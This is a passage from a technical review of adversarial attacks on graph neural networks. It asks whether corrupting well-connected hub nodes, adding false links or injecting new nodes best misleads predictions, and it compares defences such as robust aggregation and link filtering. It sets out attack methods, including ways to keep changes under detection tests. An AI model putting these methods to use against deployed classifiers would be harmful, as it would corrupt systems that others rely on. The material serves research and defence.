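Under symmetric normalisation, altering the hub does as much damage as altering 25 ordinary nodes when the noise is strong, but none when it is moderate, although the hub's influence score is the same in both cases. With weak noise, no single altered node causes an error, but two altered nodes that share a neighbour together supply 0.4 of that neighbour's weight under mean normalisation, which makes its prediction wrong. Altering nodes with overlapping neighbourhoods is wasteful only when the noise is strong.

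Finding the best set of nodes is computationally hard even if the attacker knows the thresholds, which in practice they do not. Ma, Deng and Mei therefore assumed that the thresholds follow a simple distribution and chose nodes greedily. In the version with uniformly distributed thresholds, each prediction adds to the objective the smaller of 0.01 and the weight it gets from altered nodes. Once altered nodes supply 1% of a prediction's weight, further weight adds nothing, so the attacker chooses nodes in other parts of the graph. Without this cap, the method would rank nodes by influence score.

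The noise also came from 20 GCNs trained separately on other splits of the data, so the attacker never used the model under attack. On Cora, with the top 10% of nodes by degree off limits, the GCN's accuracy fell from 85.5% to 77.6% when the attacker altered random nodes, 73.4% with the permitted nodes of highest degree, 70.0% with the earlier greedy method and 68.8% with the version using uniform thresholds. Both new methods beat all the older ones in 15 of 18 combinations of graph, model and limit. In a small synthetic graph with four communities, the more successful methods spread the altered nodes more evenly across the communities, so a node's position mattered as well as its degree.

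### Noise fitted to each node

These attacks all add the same noise to every chosen node. *GAIM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead fits the noise to each node and chooses nodes by how much damage their best noise could do. It trains a simplified GCN without ReLU as a stand-in for the model under attack. The stand-in's class scores are linear in the features, so the best change to a node's features for misleading a given neighbour is easy to compute. The attacker sets each feature to its highest or lowest allowed value, depending on the sign of its coefficient, and keeps only the few changes that help most.

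Changes that push different neighbours towards different wrong classes may cancel when the attacker combines them. Yang and colleagues therefore scored each node by the largest number of neighbours it could push into the same wrong class, and built the noise added to its features from the changes that occurred most often across those neighbours. The attack altered 1% of nodes in the citation graphs and 0.1% in two larger graphs, one of Flickr images (89,250 nodes) and one of Reddit posts (232,965 nodes). It could not alter the 10% of nodes with the highest degree. The table gives the GCN's accuracy.

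| Graph | No attack | Random nodes | Highest permitted degree | GAIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 86.3% | 82.6% | 80.0% | 67.6% |
| Citeseer | 74.9% | 70.9% | 65.8% | 57.1% |
| PubMed | 85.0% | 81.3% | 74.3% | 61.1% |
| Flickr | 51.9% | 48.0% | 47.0% | 44.5% |
| Reddit | 94.1% | 93.8% | 93.7% | 73.1% |

On Reddit, choosing nodes by degree barely did better than choosing them at random, while GAIM caused about 210 errors per altered node. Yang and colleagues think this is partly because the Reddit features have such a wide range that the attacker could make very large changes. Nodes outside the top 10% can also be well connected, since the average Reddit node has about 100 links.

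Most of GAIM's advantage comes from the noise. When it used the same noise for every node, it cut the GCN's accuracy on Cora only to 77.7%, so fitting the noise more than doubled the drop in accuracy. The attacker's choice of feature changes can therefore matter more than which of the permitted nodes they alter.

The older selection methods did surprisingly badly against the GCN on Cora. The 2020 greedy method and both 2021 methods left accuracy between 83.1% and 83.6%, doing less damage than random choice. But against the attention network, the same three methods did more damage than GAIM. Choosing by degree is simpler and more reliable. In all three studies, with the top 10% off limits, attacking the permitted nodes with the highest degrees did more damage than attacking random nodes for every model on every real graph, though on Reddit the gap was sometimes negligible.

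Newer work has moved towards graphs whose nodes carry text. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) presents Badgraph, an attack that uses an "influencer retriever" to choose nodes. Accuracy fell by more than 27% with each of the three kinds of GNN used in the retriever. That figure covers the whole attack, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from the choice of nodes.

### One altered node against one target

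An attacker who wants to change a single prediction chooses a node for a different reason. In *Single-Node Attacks for Fooling Graph Neural Networks*, Finkelshtein, Baskin and colleagues (2020) let the attacker alter a few features of one node other than the target. They ran a separate attack for each test node, so the accuracies below are the share of test nodes still classified correctly after the attack aimed at each one.

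| Altered node | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 68.5% | 78.5% |
| Random node within the target's reach | 71.5% | 47.7% | 74.3% |
| Node with the largest gradient | 64.4% | 37.5% | 68.5% |
| Target's neighbour with the fewest links | 61.2% | 34.5% | 66.0% |
| The target itself | 53.4% | 23.4% | 46.3% |

Apart from the target itself, the most effective node to change was the neighbour with the fewest links, which an attacker can find without knowing the model. This fits the weights in a GCN. Under symmetric normalisation, a neighbour with one link has a weight of 0.32 at a target with four links, while a hub with 100 links has a weight of 0.045. Changing a hub's features is therefore a weak way to attack a single target, even though the change can reach many nodes.

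However, the comparison overstates the effect of degree, because part of the gain comes from distance. The random node could be two links away from the target, while the neighbour with the fewest links is always adjacent. Attacks from at least two links away were much weaker, leaving accuracy at 76.5% on Cora.

*Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2021) argues that changing an existing node is unrealistic because it requires high authority, and proposes adding a new node instead. This objection applies most strongly to hubs, whose accounts are probably better guarded. Finkelshtein and colleagues had in mind an attacker who posts from their own account or hijacks someone else's.

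An attacker can also use the same few nodes against many targets. In *Graph Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020), Zang and colleagues found a fixed set of anchor nodes and changed the links between them and each target node. Six anchors were enough to change more than 80% of predictions on Cora. The anchors mostly belonged to the same class, which suggests that the attack works by shifting the targets' predictions towards that class.

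### Random errors at high-degree nodes

Accidental errors in features go in random directions, so averaging over neighbours removes much of their effect. Vatter, Rochau and colleagues (2025) tested this in *To What Extent Does Quality Matter?* on 12 graphs with between 2,708 and 2.4 million nodes. They altered between 10% and 100% of the training nodes' features, and in one series they made high-degree nodes more likely to be altered. With up to 40% of features altered, altering high-degree nodes more often made no significant difference to a GCN's accuracy on most graphs. Above 40%, it usually lowered accuracy slightly more than random errors did.

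This is weak evidence about hubs, because even the smallest share, 10%, covers many more features than the hubs' own, and the two ways of choosing are identical at 100%. Each result also comes from only three random seeds.

The researchers also replaced labels with random classes, at the same rate as they altered features. Accuracy stayed almost the same when they varied the size of the feature changes from 0% to 100%. The features are unchanged at 0%, so most of the lost accuracy probably came from the wrong labels. If so, the experiment is better evidence about mislabelled high-degree nodes than about their features.

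### How much is a hub worth to an attacker?

In *Attacks on Node Attributes in Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Lanier and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker full access to the model and changed the features of the K highest-degree nodes in small steps that raised the loss. They expected these nodes to have a pronounced effect on the model as a whole. But they do not state K or compare the attack with one on the same number of random nodes.

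The study also reports conflicting accuracies for the same graph (Cora), with the same kind of limit on the changes and the same size of change. One table gives 1.0% and another gives 76.1%. With changes twice as large or more, accuracy stays at exactly 31.9%. That is the share of the largest class in Cora's usual test set of 1,000 papers, so the model was probably giving every paper the same class. The study shows that an attacker with full access can break a model, but not how much the hubs' degrees contributed.

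The studies that bar attackers from altering hubs give a more careful estimate, but only for nodes just below the cutoff. On the three citation graphs, where the best-connected 10% of nodes were off limits, altering the next best-connected nodes reduced a GCN's accuracy by 1.5 to 2.9 times as much as altering random ones. On Flickr and Reddit, the ratio was about 1.3, and on Reddit the difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

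How much an attacker gains by altering a real hub depends on how damage grows with degree, which these results don't settle. In the power-law example, a node at the 10% limit has about 4.6 links, and the nodes below it have 1.8 on average. The ratio of damage between them would be 2.6 if damage were proportional to degree and 1.6 if it were proportional to the square root of degree, and both ratios are within the measured range. For a hub with 100 links, however, the first rule gives about 55 times the damage of an ordinary node, and the second gives about 7. An attacker who alters several hubs would probably gain less from each, since their neighbourhoods may overlap. Altering a few of the best-connected nodes and the same number of random ones, with the same noise, would show which figure is closer, but none of these experiments included that comparison.

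## Are hubs easier or harder to attack through links and new nodes?

An attacker needs control of an account to change its features, but may need only a friend request or a new account to add a false link to it. Such links rarely change the prediction for a hub, because each new neighbour is one input among many. For the same reason, attaching false data to a hub is a poor way to affect other nodes.

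### One new link at a hub and at a low-degree node

Suppose a model averages a node's own features with those of its neighbours, and every input to a target node is +1, which points to the correct class. An attacker then links the target to a node with the value −1. A target with d links has d + 1 inputs before the attack and d + 2 afterwards, so its average falls from 1 to d/(d + 2).

| Target's links before the attack | Weight of the new neighbour | Average after one false link | False links needed to reverse the prediction |
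|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0.33 | 3 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.50 | 4 |
| 4 | 17% | 0.67 | 6 |
| 10 | 8% | 0.83 | 12 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.98 | 102 |

A new neighbour with extreme features has a larger effect. If its value is −3, it reverses the prediction for the target with one link and produces a tie for the target with two, but the hub's average is still 0.96.

A high degree protects a node only if its neighbours mostly agree. If 60 of a hub's 100 neighbours have the value +1 and 40 have −1, then 22 false links are enough to reverse the prediction. If the split is 51 to 49, four are enough, the same number as for a node with only two neighbours that agree.

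Under symmetric normalisation, a new neighbour's weight also depends on its own degree. A newly created node whose only link is to the target has about seven times the weight of an existing hub with 100 links.

### From Nettack to Cluster Attack

Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) began this line of work in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* with an attack called Nettack. They did not know in advance whether using neighbours would make predictions more robust, because each prediction depends on several nodes, or more fragile, because one false node could affect many others.

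Nettack trains a simplified GCN without ReLU as a substitute for the model under attack. It then tries every permitted change to a link or a feature, keeps the one that moves the target furthest towards a wrong class, and repeats this until it reaches the limit on changes. In a direct attack, it changes the target's own links and features. In an influencer attack, it can change only the links and features of other nodes, and Zügner and colleagues used five random neighbours of the target.

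Each random split of the data had 40 targets, all of which the model had classified correctly. Ten had the widest margins, ten had the narrowest, and 20 were chosen at random. This rule ignores degree, and hubs are rare in a heavy-tailed graph, so 20 random nodes seldom include one. The chance that any of them is among the best-connected 1% is about 18%. Later studies copied the rule, so their success rates mostly measured attacks on nodes that weren't hubs.

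An early study, *Cluster Attack* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2021), found that targets with more links were generally harder to mislead. Wang and colleagues suggested the explanation given above, that one fake neighbour has less effect among many real ones. Their attack added four fake nodes to a graph and linked each target to one of them. The attacker could see only the targets and their surroundings, and could query the model a limited number of times. For each target, the attack searched for the fake features that would mislead it most easily, then grouped targets with similar weak points and gave each group one fake node. On Cora, it succeeded for 99% of targets when there were three and 72% when there were ten. The study put all targets with seven or more links into one group because there were so few, so it gives little evidence about hubs.

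### A benchmark with hubs among the targets

*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test so far. It compared seven attacks on six graphs in 453,461 training runs, 354,501 of them to tune the models. Five of the attacks, including Nettack, came from other research groups. The other two were GOttack, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, and a simple new baseline. The attacker knew the graph and the training labels but not the model, so it had to train a substitute.

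On the five smaller graphs, Ngo and colleagues used five random splits with 10% of the nodes for training, and three runs per split. In each run they chose 50 targets that the model had classified correctly: the ten with the most links, the ten with the fewest, the ten with the widest margins, the ten with the narrowest, and ten at random. The attacker could change one to five links per target.

Attacks succeeded far less often on hubs than on other targets. On Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, attacks that changed links succeeded on between 5% and 28% of the high-degree targets when the model was retrained on the altered graph. These rates are averages over four kinds of GNN with no defence. Attacks that changed features instead succeeded on 11.92% of the high-degree targets and 94.85% of the low-degree ones.

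The next table gives the average share of targets misled by three of the strongest attacks, without retraining, for a selection of degrees.

| Links of the target | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% |
| 2 | 84% | 83% |
| 4 | 65% | 60% |
| 6 | 58% | 51% |
| 8 | 50% | 26% |
| 10 | 31% | 35% |
| 12 | 47% | 19% |
| 14 | 6% | 0% |
| 15 | 18% | 1% |

The decline is steep but uneven. The Cora figure for 12 links has a standard deviation of 41 points, probably because few papers have exactly that many. The breakdown also stops at 15 links, far fewer than the largest hubs have, and doesn't include the number of links changed.

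To see how much the older way of choosing targets had inflated success rates, Ngo and colleagues reran the attacks without using degree to choose the targets. Success rates were on average 9.8 points lower when degree was among the criteria. The drop was 6.9 points on Cora, 7.5 on Citeseer and 15.0 on PubMed. For a GCN on PubMed with one changed link, it was 22.6 points. (The study reports these differences between rates as percentages, but they are presumably percentage points.) The average probably understates how resistant hubs are, because the target set chosen using degree also includes the ten least-connected nodes, which are the easiest to mislead.

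The importance of this result depends on what limits the attacker. Five changed links can replace all the neighbours of a low-degree node but only a twentieth of a hub's. If each fake link costs the attacker money or risks discovery, targets should be compared under the same budget. Relative to its degree, however, a hub is not especially robust. In the first table, an attack on the hub needs about one false link for each real one, while an attack on the node with a single link needs three.

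### Graphs where a high degree gives little protection

The comparison by degree covers only homophilic graphs. Ngo and colleagues also attacked GCNs on squirrel and chameleon, the two heterophilic graphs of Wikipedia pages, whose pages average dozens of links. The table shows the share of all 50 targets on which each attack misled the retrained GCN by changing a single link.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | Squirrel | Chameleon |
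|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 33.5% | 36.4% | 34.1% | 2.8% | 7.9% |
| GOttack | 33.3% | 34.3% | 35.6% | 13.6% | 27.1% |
| PR-BCD | 32.8% | 34.3% | 29.6% | 70.3% | 64.8% |
| PGD | 31.7% | 30.8% | 33.6% | 52.3% | 53.5% |
| FGA | 30.0% | 31.9% | 35.3% | 63.9% | 66.4% |
| SGA | 29.3% | 25.2% | 34.1% | 53.5% | 51.5% |
| Simple baseline | 15.5% | 16.3% | 9.7% | 34.7% | 35.6% |

On the Wikipedia graphs, the best attacks misled about two-thirds of the targets with one link, twice as many as on the citation graphs, even though the Wikipedia pages have far more links. When a page's neighbours belong to many classes, one class may lead by only a little, as in the 51-to-49 example, and a single link can erase that lead. A high degree therefore protects a node's prediction when most of its neighbours belong to the same class, and a graph's average degree is a poor guide to how well the model will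 resist attacks.

There is little evidence from large graphs, which have the largest hubs. On the citation graph of 169,343 papers, only three of the seven attacks finished within the 120-hour limit. The best of the three, SGA, examines only the part of the graph around the target. It misled a GCN on 37% of the targets when it used one link and on 59% when it used five.

### Which nodes should an attacker link together?

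An attacker may want to lower a model's accuracy on the whole graph instead of changing one prediction. *Structack* looks for the best links to add when the attacker can see the graph's structure but not its features or labels. Hussain and colleagues showed that in a linear GCN, the effect of a neighbour's features is inversely proportional to the square root of the neighbour's degree, then tested whether links to low-degree nodes make attacks more effective.

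In one experiment, the nodes of each graph were sorted into ten equal groups by degree, and 5% more links were added between random members of two groups. A GCN trained on the altered graph lost the most accuracy when both groups had low degrees and the least when both had high degrees. In a similar test, links between nodes far apart in the graph did more damage than links between nearby nodes. Distant nodes are more likely to be in different communities, and so in different classes.

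Structack combines the two findings. To add k links, it takes the 2k nodes with the lowest degree, or the lowest score on another measure of centrality, splits them into two halves, and pairs nodes across the halves to make partners as dissimilar as possible. Hussain and colleagues tried 24 versions, each with a different way of choosing or pairing the nodes. The table shows the GCN's accuracy under the seven best versions, random links, and the most damaging of four attacks that use features or labels, all with a budget of 5% of the links.

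| Graph | No attack | Random links | Structack, seven best versions | Best attack with more information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 71.9% | 72.6% | 71.3–71.9% | 63.8% |
| Cora | 83.4% | 80.6% | 78.4–79.0% | 75.2% |
| Cora ML | 85.1% | 82.2% | 80.1–80.5% | 80.0% |
| Political blogs | 94.7% | 83.6% | 75.3–78.9% | 77.0% |
| PubMed | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.2–84.8% | 82.6% |

On Cora ML and the political blogs, Structack did about as well as attacks with access to much more information, but on Citeseer it had almost no effect. On Cora, its 253 added links caused about 100 extra errors among 1,988 test papers, compared with about 57 for random links. The choice of nodes mattered more than how they were paired, since picking low-degree nodes and linking them at random beat half of the other versions. The fastest version took under two minutes on PubMed, where one of the better-informed attacks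 took 26 hours.

Hussain and colleagues attribute the result to symmetric normalisation, but a simpler explanation would also apply under mean normalisation. A new link between two low-degree nodes changes their averages more than a new link between two hubs does, because low-degree nodes average over fewer neighbours. The experiments used only a GCN with symmetric normalisation, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations.

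In a two-layer GCN, moreover, the discount on a hub applies mainly to the hub's own features. The hub also passes on a sum over its neighbours, which grows with the square root of its degree. In the linear model, the total weight that reaches a target t through a new neighbour w is

(1/√dₜ) × (average of 1/√d over w and its neighbours),

where dₜ is the target's degree after the attack. The degree of w itself cancels out. Linking a target to a hub therefore brings in about as much outside information as linking it to an ordinary node with similar neighbours. Almost all of that information comes from the hub's neighbours, though, so the link is harmful only if those neighbours point to a wrong class.

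*GOttack* (Alom, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) describes the best places to attack by their position in small patterns. Five connected nodes can form a chain, a star or many other shapes, and positions that are interchangeable by symmetry, such as the two ends of a chain, make up an orbit. GOttack concentrates on two orbits, numbered 15 and 18 in the usual catalogue. Orbit 15 is the end of a five-node chain, and orbit 18 is the end of the long arm of a chain that forks. Nodes in both positions have only one link within the pattern. Hubs mostly occupy the centres of patterns. For example, a hub with 100 neighbours that have no links to each other is the centre of 3.9 million five-node stars. GOttack's preferred positions should therefore belong mainly to nodes that are not hubs, which fits the results of Structack.

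Nettack considers every possible link to the target, while GOttack considers only links to nodes in its chosen positions. In the benchmark, the two attacks misled nearly the same share of GCN targets with one link on the three citation graphs, and GOttack took less than half the time on each. This is some evidence that these positions matter, since the small set of nodes in them seems to include links that mislead the model, at least in homophilic graphs.

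### A simple attack that links targets to hubs

The baseline that Ngo and colleagues designed does nearly the opposite of Structack. For each change, it decides at random whether to add or remove a link. To add one, it randomly samples nodes that are not the target's neighbours and links the target to the sampled node with the most links. To remove one, it samples the target's original neighbours and cuts the link to the one with the highest feature score, which is the sum of the absolute values of that neighbour's features and those of the nodes around it. The baseline needs no substitute model and takes a fraction of a second for 50 targets on Cora.

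With one changed link and a retrained GCN, this attack misled about half as many targets as the other attacks did on average on Cora and Citeseer, and less than a third as many on PubMed. This is consistent with the formula above, because a hub found at random brings in a mixture of features that may not favor any particular wrong class. Even so, the attack beat random changes in 84% of the settings that Ngo and colleagues compared, and it ranked near the top on the Wikipedia graphs.

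Its results there varied a great deal. Against a GCN on squirrel, without retraining, the baseline misled 25% of targets on average with one link, with a standard deviation of 33 points, so it must have worked very well against some of the trained models and hardly at all against others. One possible reason is that tuning could choose a plain sum over neighbours instead of an average, which would let a hub overwhelm a low-degree target. Suppose a target and its four neighbours all have four links. After two layers, a plain sum adds up 25 terms for the target, and one link to a hub with 100 links adds about 100 more. Ngo and colleagues do not report which tuned models used a sum, so this explanation remains a guess.

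### Attaching new nodes

An attacker can also create new nodes instead of linking existing ones. *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* describes an attack that adds one node with one link, to either the target or one of its neighbours, and adjusts the new node's features and link together to mislead a trained GCN. Every node in three graphs was the target of a separate attack, after which the GCN misclassified 100% of targets on a graph of Reddit posts, 98.60% on a graph of products and 94.98% on Citeseer.

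These figures include the nodes that the GCN had already misclassified, between 8% and 22% of the test nodes. The Citeseer result also depends on how much text the new paper may contain. When the limit was the average number of distinct words per paper instead of the maximum, the rate on the test nodes was 86.97%.

The larger problem for the question of hubs is that the researchers removed most of Reddit's links when they prepared the graph. They kept a random sample of about 12,000 of its 232,965 posts, and then only the largest connected piece of that sample. Because they sampled about one post in 20, a sampled post with 100 links keeps about five. The average degree was 3.7 in their graph, compared with about 100 in the full graph. A new neighbour has a weight of about 18% at a node with 3.7 links and 1% at a node with 100.

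*Cluster Attack*, by Wang and colleagues, reports success rates on the full Reddit graph of only 15% with 12 targets and 12% with 16, averaged over 100 random draws. On the citation graph of 169,343 papers, where the average degree is about 14, the rates were 67% and 59%. Degree alone doesn't explain the gap between 100% and 15% on Reddit, because each fake node in *Cluster Attack* had to mislead three or four targets at once and the attacker learned about the model only through queries. Still, the attack succeeded less often on Reddit than on the citation graph, as expected from the arithmetic.

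The limited evidence consistently suggests that attaching a new node to a hub does little damage. *Single Node Injection Attack* includes a baseline that gives the new node the features of a random existing node and prefers to link it to whichever of the target and its neighbours has the most links. This attack raised a GCN's error rate by at most about two percentage points on the three graphs, and it did worse than linking to one of the same candidates at random. If the new node attaches to a hub next to the target, its features are averaged with those of the hub's other neighbours before they reach the target. In a two-layer model with mean normalisation, if the target has four links and the hub has 100, the new node's weight at the target is 0.2%, compared with 11% if it links to the target directly. The random nodes that Varun and colleagues attached to hubs in locally private networks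 also did little damage.

### Attacks that must look normal

An attacker who adds many links may be detected because the graph's degree distribution changes. Zügner and colleagues therefore let Nettack make only changes that pass a statistical test. The test compares how well the data fit a single power law for the original and altered degrees together with how well they fit a separate power law for each. An ordinary test would flag a difference when its statistic exceeds 3.84. Nettack must keep the statistic below 0.004, a limit so strict that two samples from the same power law would fail 95% of the time.

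This test allows more added links at hubs than at ordinary nodes. It uses only the number of nodes above a minimum degree and the sum of the logarithms of their degrees. An extra link raises that sum by 0.01 at a node with 100 links and by 0.41 at a node with two. Links between low-degree nodes, which Structack finds most damaging, are therefore also among the easiest to notice.

Hussain and colleagues used a different test of whether an attack is noticeable. It compares the share of nodes with at most one link, at most two links and so on, before and after the attack. They ran the same test on how closely each node's neighbours are linked to each other, and counted an attack as unnoticeable if neither test found a significant change. The versions of Structack that choose nodes by degree could add at most 0.75% more links to Cora before a test found such a change, compared with 2.5% for random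 links.

A short calculation explains the limit. For the 2,485 papers in their version of Cora, the test detects an attack when one of these shares changes by more than 3.9 percentage points. To add k links, Structack gives one extra link to each of the 2k papers with the fewest links. If these papers all had one link before, the share of papers with one link falls by 2k/2,485. That is 3.1 points when the attack adds 0.75% more links and 4.0 points when it adds 1%, so the test detects only the larger attack. The same calculation reproduces the limits that Hussain and colleagues report for the other four graphs, which range from 0.2% to 1%.

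The accuracies in the Structack table were measured after adding 5% more links, so either test would have exposed the attack on all five graphs. But Hussain and colleagues point out that real networks gain and lose links all the time. A defender would have to tell an attack from ordinary changes, which is harder than comparing two snapshots.

### Controlling a hub and misleading a hub

Hubs seemed valuable to an attacker in feature attacks, but in link attacks their predictions are hard to change and they are poor places to attach a fake node. These results are consistent because an attacker chooses both which node's data to corrupt and which node's prediction to change.

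Suppose a hub in a two-layer model with mean normalisation has 100 links, and each of its neighbours has four. The neighbours aren't linked to each other and share no neighbour except the hub. An attacker who controls the hub's features supplies 4% of the input to each of the 100 neighbours and to each of the 300 nodes one step further out. An attacker who only links a new node to the hub supplies 0.5% of the input to the hub and 0.2% to each neighbour. If the attacker instead links the new node to an ordinary node with four links, the new node supplies 11% of the input to that node and 3.3% to each of its neighbours.

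The new node's total weight in other nodes' predictions is similar whether it links to the hub (about 0.20) or to the ordinary node (about 0.24). Linking to the hub spreads that weight so thinly that it would probably change no predictions, while linking to the ordinary node puts most of it on five predictions and may change one or two.

The best node to use therefore depends on the attacker's abilities and goal. A hub is the most useful node to control for damaging many predictions by altering existing data, if its features can change enough to affect predictions in which they have a weight of only a few per cent. To change the prediction for one ordinary node, an attacker does better to use a neighbour with few links, as Finkelshtein and colleagues found, or to attach a new node directly to the target.

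## Which models and defences limit the damage a corrupted hub can do?

A defence can change the weights a model gives to neighbours, the links it uses, the vote that produces a prediction, or the labels it learns from. Several defences mainly strengthen the hub's own prediction, which is already hard to change. The low-degree nodes around a hub need more help but are harder to protect because they have few other sources of information.

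### Mean, symmetric and attention weights

None of the standard weightings protects against both altered features and wrong labels. Symmetric normalisation reduces a hub's weight at each neighbour but gives its label extra influence in training. Mean normalisation neither reduces the hub's weight nor gives its label extra influence. An attention network can learn to ignore a hub, but an attacker who controls the hub's features also affects its attention weight.

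The choice of network makes a modest difference when the attacker changes links. In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, Nettack misled 48% of targets in a retrained GraphSAGE and 53% to 57% in the other three undefended networks, averaged over the three citation graphs and one to five changed links. GraphSAGE processes a node's own features separately from its neighbours', which may explain its small advantage.

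### Replacing the average

In any weighted average, a single neighbour with extreme enough values can move the result as far as the attacker likes. In *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) addressed this with robust aggregation, an idea from statistics. The breakdown point of an aggregation rule is the smallest share of its inputs that an attacker must control to move the result without limit. That is one of the n inputs for the average and ⌊(n+1)/2⌋, about half, for the median, where n includes the node itself. A trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest inputs and averages the rest, lies in between, depending on how many it discards.

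The benefit depends on the target's degree. In this example, a target's inputs, including its own, are divided equally among the values +3, +1 and −1, and a positive result means the correct class. A target with two neighbours has one input of each value, and a target with 50 neighbours has 17 of each. The attacker links the target to nodes with the value −10. The trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest quarter of the inputs.

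| Target | False links that make the average wrong | False links that make the median or trimmed mean wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2 neighbours | 1 | 2 |
| 50 neighbours | 6 | 18 |

The node with 50 neighbours can withstand 12 more false links than before. The node with two neighbours gains almost nothing, because one false link brings its median down to zero, which is a tie.

A robust rule doesn't help a node whose only link goes to a corrupted hub. The node has only two inputs, its own and the hub's, and two values alone aren't enough to identify the false one. In the star with one hub and 99 leaves, a robust rule would therefore protect the hub from corrupted leaves, but it wouldn't protect any of the leaves if the hub were corrupted.

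Each input in a GNN is a list of numbers, and the median does not extend to lists in a single obvious way. Geisler and colleagues started from the medoid, the input with the smallest total distance to all the others, and softened it into a weighted average that a network can train through. The weight of input i is proportional to

exp( −(1/T) Σⱼ ‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖ ),

where T is a setting called the temperature. A very low T gives the medoid and a very high T gives the ordinary average. Suppose there are c clean inputs close together and b false ones at a distance p. Each false input then has a total distance of about cp to the others, and each clean one about bp. The weight of a false input relative to a clean one is exp(−(c−b)p/T). If c is larger than b, this shrinks faster than p grows, so moving the false inputs further away makes them count for less. The soft medoid therefore has the best possible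 breakdown point, one half, at any finite temperature. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) proves the same for a related rule, the soft median.

To compare models, Geisler and colleagues classified many randomly altered copies of a graph, took the majority prediction for each node, and calculated how many added or deleted links that prediction provably withstands. They then added up the shares of nodes whose predictions stay correct under each combination of added and deleted links. Higher scores in the table mean more robustness.

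| Model on Cora ML | Robustness score | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 1.84 | 82.3% |
| Graph attention network | 1.26 | 80.6% |
| GCN with extra links | 1.98 | 83.5% |
| Median with extra links | 2.38 | 80.1% |
| Medoid with extra links | 4.05 | 72.4% |
| Soft medoid with extra links, T = 1 | 4.31 | 82.3% |
| Soft medoid with extra links, T = 0.2 | 5.60 | 77.0% |

The extra links come from graph diffusion, which connects each node to others that a short random walk from it is likely to reach. They address the problem in the worked example. When Geisler and colleagues put the soft medoid into an ordinary GCN, its benefits appeared only as node degree increased. Combining it with diffusion made low-degree nodes up to eight times as robust as in a plain GCN. Diffusion alone did little, so low-degree nodes needed both more inputs and a way of combining them that resists outliers.

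The gain came with no loss of accuracy at T = 1 and a loss of about five points at T = 0.2. The models that were more robust to link changes were less robust than the GCN to feature changes, although Geisler and colleagues found a setting that improved on this. To save time, the method uses only each node's highest-weighted neighbours (64 on Cora ML). At a hub, symmetric normalisation gives the largest weights to the neighbours with the fewest links, so the method would keep newly created fake nodes.

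### Filtering suspicious links

Link filters compare the nodes at the two ends of each link and discount or delete the link if they differ too much. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, notes that attacks concentrate on links between dissimilar nodes. GNNGuard, which Zhang and Zitnik introduced in 2020, reweights messages on this principle and drops some links entirely. It was the most effective defence that Ngo and colleagues tested. The table gives the share of targets that Nettack misled by changing one link.

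| Graph | GCN | GNNGuard | GCN, retrained after the attack | GNNGuard, retrained after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 29.6% | 6.8% | 33.5% | 7.5% |
| Citeseer | 28.1% | 4.7% | 36.4% | 6.0% |
| PubMed | 33.7% | 2.9% | 34.1% | 4.4% |

GNNGuard did better than the other defences, keeping the average rate between 5% and 6% across all seven attacks. Averaged over the defences, Nettack's success rate on retrained models fell from 53.6% to 23.6%.

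Low-degree targets probably gained the most, since they are the ones a single false link can mislead. This is an inference, because the benchmark breaks down results by degree only for undefended models. Ngo and colleagues suggest that future defences should prioritise low-degree nodes instead of treating every node alike.

A filter is much less suited to a hub whose features an attacker has altered, because the hub's links are real. Geisler and colleagues tested a simple filter that deletes a link when the words two papers have in common make up less than 1% of all the words in either. Suppose a hub and its neighbour have 18 words each, three of them in common, so the overlap is 3/33, or 9%. If an attacker adds 28 words that the neighbour lacks to the hub, the overlap falls to 3/61, or 5%. The filter keeps the link, and the altered features still reach the neighbour. A stricter threshold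 would catch the change, but it would also cut many genuine links, especially around hubs with neighbours from many fields.

The simple attack that links targets to hubs also did well against defended models, with the highest success rate in 19 of 45 defended settings without retraining and 18 of 45 with it. This may be because a hub's representation blends many nodes, so it can look similar enough to almost any target to pass a filter.

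Filters also rely on homophily. On chameleon, one of the heterophilic Wikipedia graphs, GNNGuard deleted every link, so no attack on links could succeed because the model no longer used them. A low success rate doesn't show that a model is accurate, because all the targets were nodes that the model had classified correctly, and the figures therefore leave out the correct predictions that a filter loses. RUNG, a model with robust aggregation, was the best defence on the Wikipedia graphs. With one link, each of the seven attacks misled fewer than 3% of the targets when RUNG was not retrained and between 6% and 21% when it was, compared with up to 70% for a GCN.

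### When the attacker knows the defence

Most of these tests assume an attacker who does not know which defence the model uses. Mujkanovic and colleagues warned in 2022 that graph research was repeating a mistake from computer vision where, as Ngo and colleagues put it, neglect of attackers who know the defence had led to a flood of unreliable results for defences. According to *GPromptShield* (2026), many defences fail because they look for one property that separates false links from real ones, such as a difference between the linked nodes, and an attacker who knows the property can use only links that pass the check. This restriction weakens the attack, because a false neighbour that resembles the target pulls the target's average less far.

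Evidence since then is mixed. Ngo and colleagues tested a version of the PR-BCD attack that optimises directly against the defended model, and found only marginal differences from the ordinary version. But they did not test attacks designed to get around a particular defence's central mechanism, so the 6.8% for GNNGuard on Cora should not be taken as a limit on what an informed attacker could do. *RGDM* (2026) tests a defence that trains an existing robust model on additional, generated graph structures. Although the attacker knew about these structures and attacked the final graph, the defence improved on the existing model by a statistically significant margin on every data set. The paper presents this as support for robustness to the tested attacks at one fixed budget, not as a guarantee.

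### Proving that a prediction cannot change

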